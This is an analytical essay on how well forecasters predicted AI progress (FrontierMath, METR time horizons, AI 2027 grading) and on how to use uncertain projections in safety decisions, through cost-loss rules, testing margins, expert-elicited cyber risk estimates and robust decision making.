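In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

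Todd's own forecasts are useful here because he published ranges for some of them. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

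He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the old one. Averaging the two hid his uncertainty about which would continue.

Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right 26% of the time. Two of the three successes are provisional, because they concern METR's 80% horizon and company revenue at the end of 2026, and Todd was writing in October. Superforecasters had expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd puts the July figure at $100 billion. He gives no range for the superforecasters, so their miss shows that their central estimate was too low,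 but not whether the outcome fell outside their range. Todd's own median of $225 billion may prove too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Outcomes are known for 38 of the questions. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

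How much worse the superforecasters did than the experts depends on the scoring rule. Their Brier score for the Olympiad is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, a small gap given that the experts assigned the event almost four times the probability. The gap is clearer with the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The superforecasters score 3.8 and the experts 2.5. The logarithmic score is more informative than the Brier score for rare events with large consequences.

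The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So these forecasters did not generally underrate new technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the rule.

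The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel, which Todd joined. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. If Todd's 53% refers to the same problems, AI had nearly reached that score by the end of 2025. When the panel answered one of its first questions again in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

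The way forecasters revise their forecasts is also evidence of how well they use information. If they use all the information they have, their probability for an event is as likely to be too low as too high on average, so nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise it. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart. One large revision may reflect surprising news, but a long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that forecasters are updating too little each time.

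### A scenario faster than events

Most forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on their scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

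Progress can be slower than the scenario and still faster than most people expected, because the scenario was much faster than almost anyone's forecast. For example, if a scenario has a score rising by 12 points in a year and most forecasters expect 5, an actual rise of 9 is 75% of the scenario's pace and almost twice what most forecasters expected.

AI 2027 was also meant as the single most likely course of events, not a median. Waiting times usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely date before the median. If the logarithm of the wait for a milestone is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the median wait is 45 months, then the most likely wait is $45\,e^{-0.49}$, or about 28 months, and the milestone has only a 24% chance of arriving by then. Events should fall behind such a scenario about three times in four even if the forecaster's distribution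 is exactly right, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself show that the forecast was too aggressive.

The 65% is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, rather than the predicted two or so. Its annualized revenue of roughly $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, when the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion.

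The result also depends on how graders average the predictions and which version of the forecast they use. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category, which gives 58 to 66%, whereas the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph they had published.

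The rise from 65% to a central estimate of 80% implies a large increase in pace. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from April to December 2025 covered about six months of the scenario. At 80%, the sixteen and a half months up to the August update covered about 13. Events would then have covered about seven months of the scenario in the seven and a half months after New Year, which is nearly full speed. This assumes that the two gradings are comparable. Using 70% or 90% for August instead puts the pace after New Year anywhere from three-quarters of the scenario's speed to 1.2 times it.

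### Why so many outcomes settle so little

Many AI forecasting questions depend on the same development, so they resolve together. For example, after companies began training models to reason, scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all rose. The formula for repeated runs on one task also applies to forecast errors. If every pair of errors among 40 forecasts has a correlation of 0.3, the 40 outcomes carry about as much information as three independent ones.

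The superforecasters' four misses on AI count less against them if the results were correlated. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the results on three benchmarks and the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening was about 1 in 32,000, which would discredit the forecasts. If the same burst of progress would produce all four, the joint chance could be as high as the smallest of these probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a bad result.

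Accurate forecasts over a year or two are also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when AI will reach thresholds it has not yet reached. Nobody has a record of predicting Automated Coders, since none has arrived. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Better short-range forecasters don't solve this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how their accuracy declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about what would follow if some event occurred.

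A bias towards slow forecasts may not last, because forecasters learn. Todd says that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025. Forecasts can also quickly become too high. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Someone who now adjusts every forecast towards faster progress to allow for past underestimates may be correcting an error that others have already corrected.

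Sometimes the test changes before the forecast resolves. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date for crossing a threshold is meaningful only if the stated uncertainty includes changes in the measuring instrument. Its author tried to forecast AI milestones and found that the public record couldn't support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The 2025 survey had several of these measurement problems. An update in July changed most of OSWorld's tasks. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome was decided by Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. One question about AI persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework.

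### Testing a trend on the models that came after it

Forecasters can check a method without waiting years for outcomes by running a *backtest*. They fit the trend using only the data available at some past date, predict the results of models released later, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 test for acceleration. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), an earlier version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, reports having too little data for such a test.

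*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) divides models into four groups by release date, fits a forecasting method to the oldest group, and predicts the next group's scores. It then adds that group to the fit and repeats. Predicting scores on six benchmarks from a model's release date gave a typical error of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when predicting from a summary of the model's other benchmark results. Only the first error is for a forecast made in advance, since a model's other results are unknown until someone has tested it.

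*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* backtests the capability score that became the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the best models' scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated scores over the next year. The paper chose that cutoff, just before reasoning models appeared, to be as unfavourable as possible, so a slight miss is a fairly good result. In simulations, the paper's method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months at moderate noise levels, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If a forecaster thinks an acceleration is 20% likely, a reported acceleration raises that probability to only about 40%, even if the method never misses a real one.

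Prediction errors grow as the gap between the models being compared widens. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses AI judges to compare models from early 2026 with older reference models and predict their capabilities. On science tasks, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Predicting older models from newer ones was no easier, so the problem was the gap between the models rather than the direction of progress. These were not trend forecasts, but the results are a reason not to use errors measured six months ahead to set the range for a three-year forecast.

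These figures are all average errors. Published data on how often stated ranges contained the outcome are hard to find for capability trends, and the nearest example concerns numbers of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) compares its 90% ranges with how many models exceeded three levels of training compute in each year from 2020 to 2023. All 12 outcomes fell inside their ranges. In four cases the range was zero to zero and the outcome was zero, which leaves eight informative cases. If each range had a 90% chance of containing its outcome and the outcomes were independent, all eight would fall inside 43% of the time. They aren't independent, because a model above the highest level is also above the other two. The median prediction equals the outcome in half of these eight cases, so the forecasting model may well have used the same data it is compared with.

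METR's trend can be tested because its first version is old enough to compare with later models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, gives a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025, 172 days for 2023–2025, and about three months for models from 2024. METR warned that extrapolating from the short periods would not be robust. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending each trend from there by 21 months, to November 2026, gives the following forecasts.

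| Trend | Forecast horizon | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 207-day doubling (2019–2025) | 8.5 hours | 27 hours |
| 172-day doubling (2023–2025) | 13 hours | 27 hours |
| Three-month doubling (2024 only) | 128 hours | 27 hours |

METR's 95% interval for the long trend, 162 to 223 days, gives a range of 7 to 15 hours. METR calculated that interval in January 2026, with almost a year more data than a forecaster had when the paper appeared, and the range still doesn't include the 27 hours. But the 27 hours comes from a different task suite. If the new human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the comparable horizon is about 12 hours, which is within the range. Whether the range held therefore depends on the size of a measurement error that nobody has precisely determined.

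### Using past errors to widen a range

If errors are roughly normal, a forecaster can turn measured coverage into a multiplier. Let $z_{\text{stated}}$ be the number of standard deviations that a range with the stated coverage should extend each way, and $z_{\text{actual}}$ the number that matches the coverage achieved. Each side of the range should then grow by the factor

$$k = \frac{z_{\text{stated}}}{z_{\text{actual}}}$$

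*QuantSightBench* (2026) tested language models as forecasters of numerical quantities. The models' 90% ranges contained 61.5% to 79.1% of outcomes, depending on the model. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% range should extend 1.645 standard deviations each way. The best model's ranges extended about 1.26, so they should have been 1.3 times as wide, and the worst model's should have been 1.9 times as wide.

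For the survey about 2025, the multiplier is 1.06 for all seven questions together but 1.6 for revenue alone. The 1.6 is more relevant to forecasts of AI's economic effects, although it comes from a single outcome.

Applying a multiplier to a range keeps its original shape, which is a drawback when errors accumulate. A forecaster can instead build the range from past errors, measured over a similar length of time and in units that suit the trend, such as doublings. METR's long trend missed by about 1.7 doublings in 21 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, or 22 months away at the latest pace. The same error per month would add up to about 1.8 doublings by then, shifting the date the trend reaches a working year by more than six months. For a working month, which is 9.5 months away, the error would be about 0.8 doublings, or just under three months.

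Those figures assume that the error comes from a wrong growth rate and so increases in proportion to time. A forecaster with only one past miss can't check that assumption or tell whether an error of 1.7 doublings is typical.

The long trend underestimated the pace of progress. That error is a reason to widen the range, but it justifies an earlier central date only if its cause is still at work. The trend failed largely because it averaged slow early years with faster recent ones, and METR's 3.6-month doubling time no longer includes the early years. Adding a correction for slowness to a forecast that already uses the faster rate would count the same evidence twice. Until there is a reason to expect errors in one direction, the range should be widened in both.

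## Using uncertain projections in decisions

Widening a forecast's range in both directions doesn't move its median, but it can change what people should do. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and avoids a loss of $L$ if some event happens by a given date. If the event has a probability $p$ of happening by then, going without the precaution costs $pL$ on average, so taking it is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

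The median date doesn't appear in this rule. If the given date is early, $p$ comes from the tail of the forecast.

In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027. If a precaution against arrival by that June costs a twentieth of the loss it avoids, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so Lifland should take it even though his median is two and a half years later. If it costs a quarter of the loss, the probability has to exceed 25%, and he should not take it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and his 10th percentile was January 2027, which by interpolation gives about a 30% chance by June, so he should take the precaution at either cost. At the lower cost, the two can agree to take the precaution without settling whose median is right.

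A forecast's spread can matter as much as its median. Two forecasts might both have a median 24 months away and normally distributed errors, but standard deviations of 6 and 12 months. The chance of the event within a year is then 2% in the narrow forecast and 16% in the wide one, so only the wide forecast justifies a precaution that requires at least a 5% probability. For dates after the median, a wider spread lowers the probability, so the chance within three years is 98% in the narrow forecast and 84% in the wide one.

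$L$ is only the loss that the precaution would avoid. A safeguard that works half the time avoids half as much loss on average, which doubles the probability needed to justify it. The rule also compares averages, so anyone who could not recover from the loss should give that loss more weight.

### A safety margin for the time horizon

The horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November is 9.5 months short of a working month at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the true horizon is $m$ times the measured one, $\hat h$, the wait until the threshold $H$ is

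$$D\log_2\left(\frac{H}{m\,\hat h}\right)$$

With $m = 2$, the true horizon is 54 hours and the wait is 5.9 months, so the crossing comes in May 2027 instead of September. With $m = 2.3$, which ErnestScribbler gives as the size of a large systematic error in the human times, the wait is 5.1 months. A developer that needs six months to prepare has time to spare if the measurement is right, but is already late if the true horizon is twice as long.

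The same formula determines how soon to test again. Suppose that a developer needs $r$ months to put safeguards in place once a test shows that they are necessary. The time until the next test, $\tau$, plus those $r$ months must fit into the shortest plausible wait:

$$\tau \le D\log_2\left(\frac{H}{m\,\hat h}\right) - r$$

If safeguards take three months, a developer that allows for a factor of two should test again within 2.9 months. Without that margin, the formula gives 6.5 months. If the trend holds, the developer will measure a horizon of about 47 hours at the next test. That would leave just enough time to put the safeguards in place, so the developer would have to start at once rather than wait for another test.

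A developer that tests at fixed intervals can turn this into a warning level, the measured horizon at which it has to start preparing:

$$W = \frac{H}{m \cdot 2^{(\tau + r)/D}}$$

If the developer tests every three months, the warning level is 26 hours, and the measured 27 hours already exceeds it. Monthly tests would raise the warning level to 39 hours and give the developer about two more months before it had to act.

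These intervals assume steady growth, but horizons jump when companies finish new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.2 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. Steady growth at the latest pace would have made it 1.6 times. A developer should therefore also test each new model before using or releasing it, even if no scheduled test is due.

### What developers' thresholds leave open

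*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers typically manage dangerous capabilities through safety frameworks that consist of if-then rules. If an evaluation shows that a model has a certain capability, the developer applies certain safeguards. Sarma and colleagues explain that the rules refer to capabilities rather than commercial release because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

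Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself under such rules, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. The rules also treat each capability separately, although an attacker may need several at once.

The if-then form also does not determine how sure a developer must be that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic's August estimate, for example, put the speed-up of the company's research just under a factor of 2, the level that has consequences under its safety policy. When the central estimate is that close to a threshold, there is almost an even chance that the true value is above it.

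A developer can use the cost-loss rule to set the margin. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up in the autumn was 1.3 to 3. Assume that this is a 95% range on a logarithmic scale and that the developer's own estimates are equally uncertain. If the developer wants to act once there is a 25% chance that it has reached a speed-up of 2, it should act when its central estimate reaches 1.7. If a 5% chance is enough, it should act at 1.4. When a framework names only the threshold, whoever interprets the results has to choose what probability is enough.

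### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

To weigh safeguards against their cost, a developer needs to estimate the harm they would prevent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware attacks. It recommends relying on experts' estimates at first, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for the risks of nuclear power plants.

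Murray and colleagues apply this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, they calculate an expected annual loss:

$$R = N \cdot a \cdot P \cdot d$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ is the damage from a successful attempt. $P$ is a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker must complete in turn, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code on it.

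The calculation starts from the hardest task an AI can solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated how much an AI at each of five ability levels would help criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. They considered ten factors at each level, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

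The experts' stated ranges varied in quality. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, and some experts gave wider ranges in such cases. For others, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group was as low as 0.08. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew with the AI's ability.

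A Monte Carlo simulation uses these ranges to estimate the expected loss. Each run takes all its inputs from one expert, so a generally pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. The simulated losses are so skewed that their mean is above the 75th percentile. A small share of very bad runs therefore accounts for much of the expected loss, and a median would leave out most of their effect.

For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists. They compared the two on the ransomware attack. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 54% too low, the expected loss is too low by a factor of ten. In some comparisons,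 the experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were more than ten times the language model's.

The width of a range can also change the expected loss when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

If the damage from an attack is between $1 million and $21 million, with a best guess of $2 million, the mean is $5 million. Lowering the top of the range to $9 million reduces the mean to $3 million. A similar effect contributed to the results in two of the nine cases, where giving attackers the best current AI appeared to lower the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for attacks with AI than for those without.

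Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers yet. The model leaves out how defenders would respond, and experts find it hard to estimate rare, catastrophic losses. Its inputs also go out of date. The simulation's "state of the art" was an AI that solved 55% of Cybench, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. For now, the model is most useful for finding where experts disagree. Murray and colleagues also suggest that, instead of an expected loss, some decision-makers would prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is the kind of probability the cost-loss rule requires.

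### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

When people can't agree on probabilities, they can look for a plan that works acceptably across many models and assumptions instead of the plan with the best weighted average. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this *robust decision making*. The analysis runs "backward" from a proposed plan:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
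2. Analysts simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail.
4. The participants change the plan to cope with those conditions, or decide that doing so would cost too much, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

A water agency in Southern California used this method to check a long-range plan that had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Most of those failures came from the same combination of less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency then considered keeping the same first steps but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and responding if it was. That reduced the number of failures to about 30 without a better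 climate forecast.

The example below shows how this approach differs from averaging. It uses illustrative costs, in arbitrary units, for a government facing three possible speeds of AI progress. A plan's *regret* in a given future is its cost there minus the cost of the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Fast progress | Medium progress | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear evidence | 100 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
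| All safeguards now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Groundwork now, the rest if a trigger occurs | 45 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, describes two rules for choosing a plan without probabilities. The *max-min* rule picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means adopting all safeguards now. The review describes this rule as often too conservative. *Min-max regret* compares each plan with the best plan for each scenario and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here means doing the groundwork now.

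One objection is that the choice of futures can affect the decision as probabilities would, without anyone having to defend those probabilities. If an analyst leaves out fast progress as implausible, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, at 5. If the analyst instead adds an extreme future in which the plans cost 300, 50 and 150, putting all safeguards in place now comes out best. A future that is left out is in effect given a probability of zero, while one that is included can determine the result however unlikely it is. Even counting failures, as in the water study, treats all 200 cases as equally likely.

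Lempert and colleagues make a similar complaint about traditional scenario planning, where the choice of a few scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. Using hundreds of cases helps, but someone still has to decide how far each assumption may vary. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work out solutions together, which at least makes such choices visible.

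Forecasters can make an uncertain projection more useful by reporting which assumptions would change the decision. Lempert and colleagues did this in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert's team varied 17 assumptions in simulations. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money in the simulations at almost any share above zero.

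The same approach works for the three plans in the table. If medium progress is half as likely as slow progress, groundwork now has the lowest average cost when the probability of fast progress is between 8% and 55%. People whose estimates differ but fall within that range don't need to resolve their disagreement before acting.

### Which extra evaluation would change the decision

An evaluation can improve a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. The *value of information* is the average loss from the best decision made now, minus the average loss from the best decision made after seeing the result.

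Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, which a precaution would prevent. An evaluation gives a warning in 80% of cases where the event is coming and in 20% of cases where it isn't. The probability of the event rises to 31% after a warning and falls to 2.7% without one.

| Cost of the precaution | Best choice without the evaluation | Average cost without it | Average cost with it | Value of the evaluation |
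|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Take it | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 25 | Go without | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | Go without | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The evaluation is equally accurate in every row, but it has no value when the precaution costs very little or a great deal, because the decision is the same whatever the result. It makes sense to take a precaution that costs 2 even without a warning, and to skip one that costs 50 even after a warning.

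The same test applies to METR's horizon. A developer that needs six months to prepare has to start now if it allows for the true horizon being 2.3 times the estimate. If better human timings cut that factor to 1.3 and left the estimate at 27 hours, the developer could wait about two months. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial. The timings are worth buying only if the chance of a two-month delay is worth more than that to the developer. They wouldn't change the decision for a developer that needs 18 months, because models would cross the threshold in 14 months even if the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than measured.

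Measuring uplift could affect more decisions, because existing estimates differ enough to move the Automated Coder's date by more than two years in the simple formula. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new method. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

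Everyone in the pilot could use AI, so METR avoided the problem of its second developer trial, in which many developers refused to work without it. But the 1.8 figure measures the gain from one model to another, not the uplift over having no AI, and it comes from a single task. Repeating the test with each new model could show how fast uplift is growing, which forecasters now infer largely from staff surveys.

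Some useful measurements are much cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by surveying staff, tracking how researchers divide their time and recording where they use AI for high-stakes decisions. Measurements can be more informative together than alone. If a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions and also finds more defects in the AI's work, it has a much stronger reason to add human review than if only one of the two has risen.

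### Triggers and unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their plans if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either development would call for revising the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress.

However, they advise against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. The multiweek project is an example. At the latest pace, METR's 50% horizon would reach two working weeks (80 hours) in under six months, but the 80% horizon would take about a year longer, and neither would show that an AI can finish a real project inside a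 company. A trigger should therefore at least specify the kind of task, the success rate and who will measure it.

They also recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should be based on demonstrated capabilities and the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can be based on observed job losses and wages, but governments have to build the necessary programmes years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

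Acting too early and acting too late can both do harm, though supporters of early action often argue that delay does more. Sarma and colleagues accept that a government that acts late could face dangerous AI systems without safeguards, and that this failure would be easy to see. The harms of acting too early are easier to overlook because they are spread out and delayed. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source and defensive uses, and discourage research that nobody will ever know was possible.

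In the cost-loss rule, $C$ is too small if it leaves out costs to society such as lost innovation. If a regulation costs companies 5 in compliance and society another 15 in lost innovation, and it avoids a loss of 100, the probability needed to justify it is 20%, not the 5% implied by compliance costs alone. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any precaution. If the loss is a million times the cost, a one-in-a-million chance is enough, and no forecaster can tell such a probability from one ten times smaller. Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that are useful at any speed of progress, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

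### Acting on wide ranges or waiting for better evidence

One argument for acting now is that a wide range puts more probability on early dates. Another is that the evidence may not improve in time, because surveys, trials and new tasks take months, while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A forecast by Lifland and colleagues made the present speed-up at Anthropic look very unlikely, and a measurement contradicted it three months later. A government that needs a year to pass a law could not have responded in that time.

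The case for waiting is that early evidence is often misleading and a precaution designed for the wrong problem may do harm. In January, Cotra's median prediction for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, she felt her forecast was much too conservative. A November measurement on a harder task suite gave 27 hours, which is close to her original median.

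Naam provides the strongest evidence for waiting. He reports that AI's horizons are more than 13 times longer on benchmarks than on real work inside AI companies. Even a 13-fold gap would take 3.7 doublings to close, or 13 months at the latest pace. A precaution that matters only once AI can do a month of real work would then be needed in almost 23 months instead of 9.5.

Whether to start a precaution now or wait for more evidence depends mainly on whether decisive evidence can arrive before the latest safe starting date. Suppose a precaution takes six months, and we allow a twofold margin for measurement error. If the danger arises when models reach 167 hours on METR's tasks, the latest safe starting date has just passed, and waiting for another study means accepting the risk. If the danger arises only when models can do a month of real work, and the 13-fold gap holds, about 13 months remain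 to check whether the gap does hold.

It also matters how easily a decision can be reversed. A government can close an evaluation team or repeal a reporting rule if AI progress turns out to be slow, so a wide forecast range is a good enough reason to start with measures like these. A long halt to research or a ban on open models is harder to reverse, so a government considering one has more reason to first pay for the evaluation most likely to change its mind.
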